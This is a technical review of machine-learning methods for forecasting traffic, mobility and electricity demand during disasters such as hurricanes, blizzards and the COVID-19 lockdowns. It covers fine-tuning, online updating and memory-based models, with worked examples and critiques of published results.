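Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, estimated how much of the accuracy lost on tabular data comes from concept shift, a change in P(y|x). They compared source and target outcomes over the range of inputs that both settings share. Once the inputs match, any remaining loss comes from concept shift. Concept shift accounted for over half the loss in 87.2 per cent of the 169 source–target pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points.

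One model, trained on taxi data from New York and tested in Bogotá, lost 16.1 percentage points, all of it from concept shift. A model of US traffic accidents, trained in California and tested in Oregon, lost 21.6 points, 60 per cent of it from concept shift. Reweighting the training data could not have removed the losses from concept shift. Both tests compare places rather than normal times and disasters, and the percentages are approximate. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that earlier theory provided no rigorous way to measure concept shift on real data.

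Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs cause much of the concept shift. When they added a variable for English ability to a model that predicts income, the loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. They present this as an illustration rather than a rigorous test, but it suggests that recording a missing input can remove much of the shift.

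Outside information about outcomes can also help. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) weighted medical training data using published outcome statistics. Among patients treated with surgery alone, this brought predicted risks closer to observed risks for three of five training groups, but barely changed how well the models ranked patients by risk. A traffic agency might use the overall drop in travel during past storms to correct the level of its forecasts, though this probably wouldn't help it predict which roads will be busiest.

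### Which disaster changes these methods can address

| Change | Reweighting | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuees fill an undamaged road, and the normal data include similar traffic | Can help, especially with a simple model | May hide the unusually heavy traffic |
| Traffic exceeds anything in the normal data | Cannot help, because the weights are undefined | Works only if the old relation still holds after the transformation |
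| A bridge closes, and the inputs and past data include similar closures | Can help | May hide the effect of the closure |
| A bridge closes, and the inputs omit its status | Cannot correct the changed relation | Cannot reliably correct it |
| People respond differently to the same circumstances | Cannot correct the changed relation | Cannot reliably correct it |
| Equipment records a constant fraction of trips | Can make predictions worse | Can help if people's behaviour is unchanged |

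When the operator cannot tell which row applies, a few observed outcomes from the disaster help more than aligning the inputs more closely. *Continuous Cross-Domain Traffic State Prediction via Memory-Augmented Graph Liquid Time-Constant Networks* (2026) treats input alignment alone as insufficient for traffic, so its model also adjusts its predictions to match observations from the target. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that converting tabular inputs into language-model features gave inconsistent gains by itself, but models using these features adapted well with as few as 32 target cases with known outcomes.

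## Fine-tuning a normal-time model on disaster data

A developer can train a model directly on outcomes observed during a disaster, but there are few of them. Gunkel and colleagues reviewed 23 machine-learning approaches to movement in disasters and report that the shortage of disaster data often makes training unfeasible. Fine-tuning is meant to get around this shortage by starting with a model trained on normal data and adjusting it with the few hours of disaster data available.

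### How much of the model to change

Training from scratch on disaster data avoids carrying over patterns from normal times, but the model has to learn every weight from a few days of records. In Rahman and Hasan's traffic model for Hurricane Irma, which covers 806 detectors, the first layer alone has about 650,000 weights, one for every pair of detectors. Many of these have no effect because the detectors are too far apart, but the model still has only about 100 hours of data from an evacuation to learn the rest. A network of this size can fit those hours almost perfectly, including the effects of accidents and closed lanes, and then fail on the next evacuation.

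Full fine-tuning changes all the weights too, but starts from their normal-time values. Each training step moves the weights θ a little in the direction that reduces the error on the disaster data:

θ_new = θ − η × (slope of the disaster error at θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each fine-tuning step. Suppose a single weight b, which is 0 in the normal-time model, is added to every forecast, and traffic during the evacuation hours averages 1,000 vehicles more than forecast. With squared error and η = 0.05, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so b is 100 after one step and about 651 after ten. Stopping early keeps the model close to what it learned in normal times, which is safer if the average of 1,000 comes from only three or four unusual hours.

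Freezing keeps most weights fixed and retrains the rest, often just the last layer. In a traffic model, the early layers might capture how a queue at one junction spreads to the next, while the last layer converts this into vehicles per hour. A few dozen hours of disaster data may be enough to refit the last layer. But if the frozen layers also encode the usual drop in traffic after the morning rush, they will keep passing that pattern on during an evacuation that has no morning rush.

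A developer can also train a model on ordinary and disaster conditions together, repeating the rare cases so that they count for more. Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) did this in *Deploying scalable traffic prediction models for efficient management*, using data from the weeks around five Louisiana hurricanes, in which 83 per cent of cases had no congestion. Repeating the rare cases raised the share of congested cases the model identified from 52 to 85 per cent and lowered its overall accuracy from 85 to 82 per cent.

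Rahman and Hasan chose a method that adds a gate, a small neural network that controls how much of the normal-time prediction to keep. They wanted to retain what the model had learned about how traffic moves through the road network and discard daily and weekly patterns that no longer applied.

### The gate in the Hurricane Irma model

Irma made landfall in Florida on 10 September 2017, after officials had ordered about 6.5 million people to leave. Rahman and Hasan first trained their model on 2,148 hours of normal traffic data from May to August. They then used 120 hours of data from the days before landfall, 80 per cent for training and 10 per cent each for validation and testing.

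The final model makes a forecast in four steps:

1. The normal-time model takes the latest six hours of evacuation traffic and predicts the next six. Its output is h′.
2. A separate LSTM takes information about the evacuation and produces a second output, h. Its inputs are the time of day, the hours left before landfall, the number of people under mandatory evacuation orders, and each detector's distance from the nearest evacuation zone.
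3. The gate computes f_control from the same evacuation inputs. It adds them up with learned weights and passes the result through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
4. The model combines the results:

F = f_control ⊗ h′ + tanh(h)

The symbol ⊗ means that each prediction has its own gate value. Because tanh limits h to the range from −1 to 1, the formula makes sense only if the flows are scaled to small numbers. Suppose 1 stands for 10,000 vehicles an hour, and the normal-time model predicts 0.30, or 3,000 vehicles, on a road near an evacuation zone. If the weighted sum in the gate is 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the model keeps half the old prediction, 0.15. If the second term adds 0.25, the forecast is 0.40, or 4,000 vehicles. On a road with the same normal-time prediction but far from any evacuation zone, the weighted sum might be 3, which gives a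 gate value of 0.95. If the second term adds 0.02, the forecast is about 3,050 vehicles, close to the original 3,000.

On this scale the gate can only reduce the old prediction, because its value never exceeds 1. Any extra evacuation traffic that h′ misses must come from the second term.

People don't leave the moment they receive an order, so Rahman and Hasan delayed the population figure by 18 hours. They chose this delay by trying several values in a regression on evacuation traffic.

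### Results for Irma and Ian

*Network Wide Evacuation Traffic Prediction in a Rapidly Intensifying Hurricane* applies the same method to Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida on 28 September 2022. Evacuation orders came only on the two days before landfall. The researchers used data from 766 detectors, covering three months of normal traffic and 16 hours from each of the two evacuation days. They also tested the effect of adding Facebook counts of people moving between areas.

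| Test | RMSE (vehicles per hour) | MAE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irma model, normal traffic | 226.84 | 133.82 | 0.98 |
| Irma evacuation, model unchanged | 1,440.99 | 1,009.94 | 0.21 |
| Irma evacuation, after transfer | 399.69 | 268.03 | 0.943 |
| Ian model, normal traffic | 356.47 | 215.63 | 0.95 |
| Ian evacuation, model unchanged | 1,084.36 | 746.18 | 0.55 |
| Ian evacuation, after transfer | 514.20 | 328.98 | 0.89 |
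| Ian evacuation, after transfer, with Facebook data | 393.98 | 276.32 | 0.93 |

During the evacuation, the unchanged Irma model did little better than predicting the same average flow for every detector and hour. Its RMSE was 1,441, and its R² of 0.21 implies that the constant prediction would have had an RMSE of about 1,620. Transfer cut the model's error by 72 per cent but left it 76 per cent higher than in normal traffic. For Ian, transfer without Facebook data cut the error by 53 per cent.

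The transferred Irma model sometimes predicted too much traffic. Rahman and Hasan attribute this to a drop in flows at upstream locations just before landfall, after the storm's path and the evacuation zones had changed.

### The Facebook data

Facebook data reduced the unchanged Ian model's error by only 3 per cent, from 1,084 to 1,053, but the transferred model's error by 23 per cent. A likely reason is that the Facebook values in the normal training data were typical figures for each hour and weekday, so the model could learn only from the evacuation data how an unusual surge of movement affects traffic.

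However, part of the improvement may come from information that would not be available in a real evacuation. Facebook reports movement as totals for eight-hour blocks, such as three to eleven in the morning. To get hourly values, the researchers divided each total in proportion to the traffic on the roads:

hourly movement = block total × (traffic in that hour / traffic in the whole block)

The value for 5 a.m. therefore depends on how many people moved and how much traffic there was up to 11 a.m. The inputs to a six-hour forecast made at 8 a.m. already contain some information about the first three hours of the forecast. An agency would have to wait until 11 a.m. for the same inputs. The study includes no test that uses only completed blocks, so it is unclear how much of the 23 per cent would remain.

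### What caused the gains

Both papers describe the improvement as the result of transfer learning, but the transferred models differed from the unchanged ones in two other ways. They had trained on outcomes from the evacuation itself, and they had inputs describing the evacuation. To separate these effects, let A be the error of the unchanged model, B the error of a model trained from scratch on the same evacuation hours with the same inputs, and C the error of the transferred model. Then

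A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

Only B − C measures how much the knowledge from normal times contributed. For Irma, A − C is 1,041 vehicles an hour, and C is about 400. Normal-time knowledge would account for about 800 of the 1,041 if B were 1,200, but only about 50 if B were 450. If B were below 400, there would be negative transfer.

Neither paper reports B, although Rahman and Hasan write that a simple time-series model using evacuation features would perform poorly because it would lack information on how congestion spreads. They did not test such a model. The papers also don't include a pretrained model fine-tuned without the evacuation features, which would show how much those features add.

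The Ian paper is also ambiguous about A. According to its abstract, the unchanged model was trained on normal traffic and tested on the evacuation, but the results section mentions using 80 per cent of the evacuation data for training when it introduces the same comparison. Even if the "unchanged" models were trained on evacuation outcomes, they lacked the evacuation features, so the comparison with B would still be missing.

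The published scores do rule out one simple explanation, that the transferred models merely learned to add a fixed number of vehicles to every forecast. The average signed error can't be larger than the mean absolute error. For the unchanged Irma model, removing the largest possible constant bias would leave an RMSE of

√(1,440.99² − 1,009.94²) ≈ 1,028

This is more than twice the transferred model's error. The same calculation for Ian gives about 787, compared with 514 after transfer. The models must have learned something about where or when the traffic would change. But a separate correction for each detector might have achieved much of the same improvement with only a few hundred numbers. The papers don't include that comparison either.

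Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence that the evacuation features matter. They trained their model on the periods around their five hurricanes, without first training it on months of normal traffic. The model predicts whether a road will be congested in each six-hour period. Adding the time and distance to landfall raised its accuracy from 66 to 82 per cent, and the share of congested cases it identified from 56 to 85 per cent. The training and test data came from the same five storms, so the features might be less useful for a new one.

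*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Dynamic Multi-Graph Fusion for Evacuation Traffic Prediction* (Rafi and Hasan, 2026) ranked features using a second program that hid one input at a time during training and learned to hide those that mattered least to the forecasts. Recent traffic volume ranked highest because the program hid it least often. Hours to landfall and the population under evacuation orders also ranked fairly high, while reports of crashes and other incidents ranked low. The unchanged Irma model already had recent traffic volumes and still failed, so it seems to have needed a new way of using them as well as new inputs.

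It is hard to judge how useful the features are with data from only one hurricane. Within a single storm, each value of "hours to landfall" occurs only once, so it identifies a specific hour. A network could learn that traffic on a certain road peaked 40 hours before Irma's landfall and fill in the surrounding hours correctly, without learning anything that applies to another storm. Testing on hours from the same evacuation can't show whether the network has learned a general rule, and those hours may also overlap with the training hours.

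### Tests on later hurricanes

Rahman and Hasan acknowledge that they did not test their model on other hurricanes. Later studies of Florida evacuations did not test the Irma or Ian transfer models on new storms either. Instead, they trained other models on several past hurricanes, including Hurricane Helene in September 2024, and tested them without fine-tuning on Hurricane Milton, which came two weeks after Helene.

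| Study and model | Milton, RMSE | Milton, R² | Ian, RMSE | Ian, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes*, full model | 459.8 | 0.89 | 413.2 | 0.89 |
| Same study, plain LSTM | 539.8 | 0.84 | not reported | not reported |
| Rafi and Hasan, full model | 426.4 | 0.90 | 409.7 | 0.90 |
| Same study, plain LSTM | 481.0 | 0.87 | not reported | not reported |

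The plain LSTMs come closest to the missing comparison. They were trained on evacuation features and outcomes from 11 past hurricanes, without information on how the roads connect or separate training on normal traffic. They still reached R² values of 0.84 and 0.87 on a hurricane outside their training data. This suggests that evacuation data and features can account for much of the accuracy that the earlier papers attribute to transfer from normal times.

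It doesn't settle the question for a single evacuation. The 11 hurricanes provided ten days of data each, or about 2,640 hours before subtracting gaps, compared with 96 training hours for Irma. The data also included ordinary traffic before each evacuation, so the models learned normal patterns along with disrupted ones. With so much less data, the Irma model may well have benefited more from the pretrained weights.

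The models that had no data from Ian predicted that storm about as well as the fine-tuned model without Facebook data. Their R² values were 0.89 and 0.90, compared with 0.89 for the fine-tuned model. Their RMSE was about 20 per cent lower, but they covered different detectors and hours. Fine-tuning on Ian's own evacuation therefore had no clear advantage over learning from six earlier hurricanes.

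### Evacuation outcomes arrive late

Even if fine-tuning works, an agency can't start fine-tuning until people have begun to leave. A six-hour forecast becomes a complete training case only after all six hours have passed. A full day of evacuation traffic therefore provides 19 cases, most of which overlap.

Suppose officials issue an order 48 hours before landfall and most people respond 18 hours later, the delay that Rahman and Hasan used. The agency then gets its first complete case 24 hours before landfall. By the time it has a dozen cases, only 13 hours remain, and many evacuees may already have left.

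The early hours of an evacuation can also be a poor guide to the later ones. Until 7 September 2017, forecasters expected Irma to strike Florida's east coast. Its projected path then shifted west, and officials ordered evacuations in cities such as Naples and Tampa. New orders covered about 3.4 million people on 8 September and another 2.6 million the next day. A model fine-tuned on data up to 7 September would have learned from an evacuation in which orders covered far fewer people, mostly in other places. Rahman and Hasan's training data covered 80 per cent of the evacuation hours, which an agency would not have had until the evacuation was nearly over. An agency would also have to calculate the hours to landfall from a forecast that could still change.

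*Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* describes retraining during an evacuation as impractical because there is too little time and data. The lack of data seems to be the harder problem, since training the study's model on all 11 hurricanes took about two hours on a computing cluster, and each hourly update of a small gate should take far less.

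The outcome data available for fine-tuning are incomplete. About a third of the hourly detector readings were missing in the days before Hurricane Milton's landfall, and more than half were missing on the day of landfall. In the Hurricane Irma study, Rahman and Hasan filled gaps with estimates and replaced readings above 2,500 vehicles per lane per hour, so some of the outcomes treated as observed were estimates.

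Working detectors can also miss traffic. During some hurricanes, Florida opened the hard shoulder to evacuees, but the detectors were not set up to count vehicles there. A model fine-tuned on those counts would learn to predict too little traffic on roads where the shoulder was open.

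## Adapting while the disaster unfolds

By the time an agency has enough disaster outcomes to fine-tune a model, much of the disaster may be over. Online updating starts sooner because it makes a small change to the model, or to the weights used to combine several models, after each new outcome. Another approach gives the model a memory of earlier situations, including unusual ones, so it can retrieve those that resemble the latest data.

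### Correcting today's forecast with yesterday's error

The simplest kind of update corrects the model's output and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Learning from Yesterday's Error* (Huang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) uses this approach to forecast transport demand, such as taxi and bicycle trips. It reports that subtracting each day's full error from the next day's forecast for the same hour gave worse forecasts than no correction. For example, if a model predicted 1,000 trips for eight in the morning and people made only 600, this method would subtract 400 from the next day's forecast for that hour.

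Correcting today's forecast by yesterday's error can make it worse, because yesterday's error includes noise. Suppose each day's error is a constant bias b plus independent noise with variance σ². The correction removes the bias but adds yesterday's noise to today's, so the mean squared error changes from b² + σ² to 2σ². The correction therefore helps only when the size of the bias exceeds the standard deviation of the noise, which is likely in a disaster but not on most ordinary days.

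Exponential smoothing reduces the noise by averaging over past errors:

δₜ₊₁ = αδₜ + (1 − α)errₜ

Here δₜ is the correction for day t, errₜ is the error of the uncorrected forecast, and α is the share of the old correction to keep. After a new constant bias has lasted n days, the correction removes a share 1 − αⁿ of it. In the long run, noise in the correction raises the mean squared error from σ² to 2σ²/(1 + α).

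| α | New bias removed after 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days | Added squared error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 99% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 49% | 79% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 27% | 52% | 5% |

Using bicycle and taxi data from New York, Huang and colleagues found that setting α too low or too high increased the error, and that the best value differed between datasets. Their method, FORESEE, therefore runs several versions in parallel, each with a different α. After each day it multiplies each version's weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η controls how fast the weights adjust, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If η times the squared error is 0.5 for a fast version and 2.5 for a slow one, equal weights become 88 and 12 per cent after one day.

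FORESEE also shares errors between neighbouring areas. If four areas have the same bias and independent noise, averaging their errors cuts the noise variance to a quarter without making the model slower to react. But if a flood affects only one of the four, the average reflects only a quarter of that area's change.

The full method improved accuracy on seven datasets with three underlying models. Huang and colleagues designed it for lasting changes, such as a new shopping centre or an economic downturn. Because it uses the previous day's errors, it can't help on the day an earthquake strikes.

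### One network for each past day

Fan, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Online Deep Ensemble Learning for Predicting Citywide Human Mobility*, adjust the balance between many models. They trained a separate GRU on each day of GPS records from Tokyo and Osaka, and added one that learns only from recent observations. A gating network gives each GRU a weight wᵢ and combines their predictions:

p(next place) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(next place)

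Suppose that after an earthquake, the networks for past days give a shelter a probability of 1 per cent, and the recent-data network gives it 60 per cent. If the recent-data network has 70 per cent of the weight, the combined probability is about 42 per cent.

Gunkel and colleagues report that, in a test on the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, the gate gave the recent-data network a much higher weight than the networks for past days. The high weight alone does not show that the recent-data network was accurate. The cross-entropy loss during the earthquake ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the model typically gave the true next place a probability of 82 per cent at the lowest loss and 41 per cent at the highest.

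*DeepUrbanMomentum* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2018) relies entirely on the latest movements, arguing that people's movements during a disaster are almost uncorrelated with their past ones. This claim is more plausible for the first hours than for the following weeks, when people in Haiti tended to go where they already had social ties.

Forecasts also become noisy when they use too little recent data. Gunkel and colleagues describe an LSTM that predicted population density during earthquakes. Its mean squared error was 39 per cent lower when it used the last five density maps instead of only the latest one.

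### Electricity demand in the French lockdown

France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020. The main forecasting model of EDF, the country's largest electricity provider, usually had an average error of about 1 per cent, but this rose to around 5 per cent during the first few weeks of lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested ways to automate these corrections.

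EDF's model is a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects:

demand = constant + f₁(temperature) + f₂(time of year) + … + noise

Each f is a smooth curve, fitted in this study to data from 2012 to August 2019. The inputs also include demand from one day and one week earlier. Each half-hour of the day has its own model, so each model gets only one new outcome a day.

Obst and colleagues kept the curves fixed and multiplied each by a single adjustable coefficient, θ, because refitting whole curves would require many coefficients. If closed offices made demand less sensitive to cold, for example, the temperature curve's coefficient could fall while the curve kept its shape.

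They updated the coefficients with a Kalman filter, which decides how far to trust each new outcome. For a single effect f, the update is

θ_new = θ + k(y − θf), with k = Pf/(Pf² + σ²)

P_new = P − kfP + Q

Here y is the actual demand, σ² is the variance of the noise, and P measures the uncertainty about θ. The gain k determines how much the forecast error changes the coefficient. Each outcome reduces P, and Q increases it again because θ may change before the next day.

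Obst and colleagues chose the usual Q from data recorded before the pandemic, when the coefficients changed slowly. At the start of the lockdown, they used a much larger Q for a single step so that the filter would react quickly.

Suppose f = 1, σ² = 1 and P = 0.01, and the forecast is suddenly 3 gigawatts too high. The gain is about 0.01, so the first update removes only 0.03 gigawatts of the error. If the operator first adds 1 to P, the gain rises to about 0.5, and the filter has removed about 1.5 gigawatts of the error after one day and 2.3 after three days.

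In one version, Q returns to zero after this step. The gain then falls to about 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which makes the filter less sensitive to noise but slow to respond when the lockdown ends. Another version keeps a small positive Q, which stops the gain from falling towards zero. With f = 1 and a constant gain, the filter is the same as exponential smoothing with α = 1 − k.

A Kalman filter can't correct the first day's forecast because it has no outcomes from the lockdown yet. Italy had already locked down on 9 March, and demand in both Italy and France came to follow the daily pattern of a Saturday. The researchers therefore adjusted the French model using the changes in Italian demand, which gave satisfactory forecasts from the first day. This relies on the two countries responding similarly, though not identically. If demand fell by 20 per cent in Italy and 15 per cent in France, copying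 Italy's change would leave the French forecast 5 percentage points too low instead of 15 too high.

The team also fine-tuned the full curves and combined the forecasts from different methods. They describe the resulting accuracy as close to its pre-pandemic level. They used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in real use would be somewhat larger. They also knew when the lockdown began, whereas an unannounced disaster would require an alarm to trigger the faster updates.

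### Updating neural networks in use

A neural network has far more adjustable numbers, called weights, than the French demand model. The basic method for updating them, online gradient descent, takes one training step after each new outcome. Huang and colleagues warn that a single outcome is an unreliable guide to how the weights should change, and they review recent methods that try to make the updates more stable.

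Several of these methods are forms of test-time adaptation, which originally meant adjusting a deployed model using new inputs but no outcomes. In forecasting, outcomes soon become available, so methods can use them too. ADCSD (2025) keeps the main network fixed and trains a small adapter to correct its output. ELF (2025) fits a linear model to recent data and adjusts how much weight to give its forecasts and the original model's.

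TAFAS and PETSA, both from 2025, also learn from a forecast when only part of its outcome is known. They can use the first hour's outcome without waiting for the rest, which shortens the delay that makes fine-tuning difficult during an evacuation.

Other methods include older data in each update. DSOF replays stored cases along with new ones, which reduces noise but can pull the model back towards normal conditions if most of the stored cases are ordinary. SOLID retrains the model's last layer only when it detects a shift, using recent cases with inputs similar to the current one. Under concept shift, cases from before the disaster can have similar inputs but outcomes that no longer apply.

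Huang and colleagues argue that many changes in traffic demand add a lasting bias to the forecasts, so correcting the output is enough. This would suit a closed station that loses 400 passengers every morning. It is less suited to an evacuation, where a wave of traffic can make forecasts too low in one hour and too high a few hours later.

### EAST-Net

EAST-Net forecasts the use of several kinds of transport, or visits to several kinds of places, from the latest eight readings. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Event-Aware Multimodal Mobility Nowcasting*. It produces a forecast in four steps:

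1. The network summarises the latest readings in a query vector, q.
2. It compares q with eight stored vectors, m₁ to m₈, which it learned in training. Each gets a weight φⱼ = exp(q·mⱼ)/Σ exp(q·mᵢ), so closer matches count for more and the weights add up to 1.
3. It averages the stored vectors using these weights: v = Σ φⱼmⱼ.
4. Another part of the network converts v into the weights of the network that makes the forecast.

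Even before outcomes are known, the forecasting network can have different weights in a blizzard than on a normal day. The stored vectors do not change after training.

*Learning spatio-temporal dynamics on mobility networks for adaptation to open-world events* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the paper, compares EAST-Net with other neural networks and simple methods on five datasets. The table gives the RMSE, which is not comparable between rows.

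| Test | Repeat the latest reading | Average for the same time slot | Best rival network | EAST-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blizzard Jonas, New York | 29.93 | 48.95 | 28.58 | 23.63 |
| Blizzard Jonas, Washington DC | 7.75 | 6.32 | 4.82 | 4.10 |
| Hurricane Dorian, Florida | 293.32 | 132.44 | 123.72 | 107.12 |
| COVID-19, United States | 2,385 | 2,822 | 1,023 | 800 |
| COVID-19, Chicago | 12.91 | 37.16 | 8.00 | 9.38 |

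EAST-Net's error was 13 to 22 per cent lower than the best rival's in four tests and 17 per cent higher in Chicago. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two-hour time steps in Chicago smoothed out sudden changes, and that the other models had learned the pandemic as a new normal. The Chicago training data ran until July 2020, so those models had several months of disrupted movement to learn from.

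The training data for the blizzard and hurricane tests ended before those events, which makes the tests more demanding. But each event lasted about three days in a test period of about 20 days, so the scores mostly reflect other days. The US pandemic test began in late April 2020, and its training data already included March.

Some of the improvement comes from calendar information, such as the hour, weekday and holidays, rather than from the memory. Adding only calendar information to a basic network cut the error by 19 per cent in New York and 11 per cent in Florida, while adding only the memory and the weight generator cut it by 11 and 12 per cent. The memory made a clearer difference in the US pandemic data, where it cut the error by 22 per cent while calendar information raised it by 28 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain that information about weekly routines made the predictions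 worse when people began to abandon those routines.

During the blizzard, taxi demand in New York fell to zero. EAST-Net followed the drop but underestimated demand afterwards. Graph WaveNet, one of the strongest models it was compared with, mostly repeated the latest reading.

### MemeSTN

MemeSTN searches its memory using social media activity instead of movement. In *Learning Social Meta-knowledge for Nowcasting Human Mobility in Disaster*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) counted each region's tweets containing words such as "typhoon" or "strong wind". The model uses six hours of tweet counts and movement data to forecast the next six hours of movement.

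One network summarises the tweet counts as a query vector, compares it with ten stored vectors, and averages those vectors using the same weighting formula as EAST-Net. This average determines how the model processes the hour, weekday and holiday information before that information reaches the network that forecasts movement. A Saturday evening can therefore affect the forecast differently depending on how many people are tweeting about a typhoon.

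The researchers tested MemeSTN on Japan's 2019 typhoon season, the pandemic in Japan and Florida's 2019 hurricane season. The table shows the RMSE for inflow in Japan and visits to places in Florida.

| Method | Typhoons, Japan | COVID-19, Japan | Hurricane, Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy last week, adjusted for holidays | 3,981 | 1,531 | 837 |
| Graph WaveNet, with tweets | 2,856 | 1,282 | 787 |
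| Basic network, no tweets or memory | 3,934 | 1,654 | 1,221 |
| MemeSTN without memory | 2,834 | 1,246 | 771 |
| MemeSTN with random numbers instead of tweets | 2,992 | 1,234 | 789 |
| Full MemeSTN | 2,471 | 1,125 | 719 |

Graph WaveNet had the lowest RMSE of the 11 comparison methods, and MemeSTN's was 9 to 14 per cent lower still. The memory itself reduced the error by 7 to 13 per cent.

The version with random numbers kept 64 to 86 per cent of the full model's improvement over the basic network, so most of the improvement did not come from the tweets. Calendar information may explain much of it, since the basic network had none. Real tweets reduced the error by a further 9 to 17 per cent, which supports the researchers' view that tweets contain useful information. Simply adding tweet counts to the inputs of other models gave inconsistent results and sometimes made those models worse.

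In Florida, MemeSTN's mean absolute error was 247, barely below the 253 from copying the previous week's values. Its RMSE was 14 per cent lower, so its advantage was mainly in avoiding large errors. Jiang and colleagues also plotted forecasts around the landfall of Typhoon Hagibis on 12 October 2019. MemeSTN tracked the fall in movement better than three of the other methods, but they give no separate error figure for those days.

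### New disasters as mixtures of old situations

Both models assume that a new disaster resembles a mixture of situations in their training data. Gunkel and colleagues question this assumption for severe disasters, because patterns from normal times may not be enough to describe them.

The formula for the memory weights cannot represent the case where no stored vector matches. With two stored vectors, similarity scores of 5 and 4 give weights of 73 and 27 per cent, and so do scores of −20 and −21, although both matches are far worse. The result is always a weighted average of the stored vectors. The forecast can still go beyond past values because it also depends on the latest readings, but the model processes those readings with weights derived from old situations.

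The lockdown partly supports the assumption, since working days took on the pattern of a Saturday. Obst and colleagues cite an earlier study that treated lockdown days as non-working days and forecast significantly better than the French grid operator. The Tohoku earthquake is evidence against the assumption. Fan and colleagues' ensemble could have relied on a mixture of past days, but its gate gave much more weight to the network trained on recent data.

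Wang and colleagues moved stored memory vectors between datasets to test whether they could be reused. For each of seven pairs of datasets, they used the borrowed memory both unchanged and as the starting point for further training. The borrowed memory gave a lower RMSE than the model's own memory in four of the 14 results, by at most 6 per cent, and a higher RMSE in the other ten.

| Borrowed memory | Used for | Own memory | Borrowed, unchanged | Borrowed, then trained |
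|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blizzard, New York | Blizzard, Washington DC | 4.10 | 4.81 | 3.94 |
| Blizzard, Washington DC | Blizzard, New York | 23.63 | 36.37 | 24.06 |
| COVID-19, United States | COVID-19, Chicago | 9.38 | 9.13 | 11.69 |
| Blizzard, New York | COVID-19, Chicago | 9.38 | 10.15 | 8.86 |
| Blizzard, Washington DC | COVID-19, Chicago | 9.38 | 9.23 | 10.92 |
| Blizzard, New York | COVID-19, United States | 800 | 3,419 | 1,050 |
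| Blizzard, Washington DC | COVID-19, United States | 800 | 2,145 | 1,003 |

The US pandemic model did worse with the New York blizzard memory than a baseline that predicts the average for the time slot. Further training reduced the error but left it 31 per cent higher than with the model's own memory, a case of negative transfer. Wang and colleagues point out that the blizzard data covered taxis and bicycles, while the US data covered visits to places such as shops and offices.

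A borrowed memory may also fail, even if the two disasters are similar, because a stored vector works only with the network that learned to use it. These tests therefore show that borrowing a memory is risky, but they can't determine whether a new disaster resembles a mixture of old ones.

Situations that look alike at first can also develop differently. Taxi demand in Washington almost disappeared both at Christmas and during the blizzard, so several hours of near-zero demand could indicate either one. Calendar information can identify Christmas, and tweets can indicate a storm, but neither shows how long recovery will take. After the blizzard, demand for shared bicycles took longer to recover than demand for taxis.

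A model should predict a disaster better if its training data include a similar one. MemeSTN's training data for Japan included Typhoon Krosa, which came two months before Hagibis, and the model's memory weights responded to both storms. The Florida data began only two months before Hurricane Dorian, and MemeSTN's advantage over Graph WaveNet was smallest there. This is weak evidence, because the datasets also differ in size, region and type of movement.

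### Spikes, missing data and recovery

A brief spike can distort an updated model's forecasts after the spike has passed. Suppose a festival brings 800 more people than forecast on one day. With α = 0.5, the smoothing formula adds 400 to the next day's forecast, then 200, then 100. These unwanted additions total 800 for any α below 1, so a slower update only spreads them over more days. A memory model is affected only while the spike is among its recent readings, but during that time it may match the spike to the wrong stored situation.

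A Kalman filter can handle missing data if the records mark them as missing. It skips the update and lets P, the uncertainty in its estimate, grow, so the next real observation has more influence. But if a failed detector reports zero, the filter treats the zero as a real observation. The error is largest just after an operator has raised P to speed up the response, because raising P also raises the gain. With a gain of 0.5, a single false zero would cut a forecast of 1,000 trips to 500.

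EAST-Net could treat a power cut as a blizzard, because both can reduce the recorded trips to almost nothing. MemeSTN relies on tweets, which people cannot send if they have lost their connection. Its query combines tweets from all regions, so those from less damaged areas may still indicate a disaster, but the counts from the worst-hit areas will be too low. Missing data can also affect training. Wang and colleagues suspect that months without scooter data weakened part of their model in Chicago.

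When conditions return to normal, a correction that worked during the disaster becomes an error. In the version of the Kalman filter where Q returns to zero, the gain in the simple example is only about 0.03 after 30 days, so the first update removes about 3 per cent of the error. An operator can raise P again when a lockdown ends, but a gradual recovery has no obvious date on which to do so. Inputs that still include readings from the disaster, such as last week's demand, can prolong the error.

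Models with a memory keep what they learned about normal times, so in principle they can use it again quickly when a disaster ends. However, Wang and colleagues found unusually large errors in New York on 24 and 25 January 2016, as the blizzard ended and the city recovered. EAST-Net's inputs for New York covered only the previous four hours, so old blizzard readings alone are unlikely to explain the errors on both days. Conditions during the recovery may have differed from both the blizzard and a normal day.

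Ensembles also retain a model trained on normal conditions, but may be slow to return to it. Suppose a weighting rule like FORESEE's divides the normal model's weight, relative to the disaster model's, by 7.4 on each of 14 disrupted days. After recovery, the normal model needs 14 days of equally strong evidence in its favour to regain equal weight. If the operator keeps every weight at or above 1 per cent, the normal model's weight exceeds the disaster model's on the third day.

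## Transfer from past disasters to new ones

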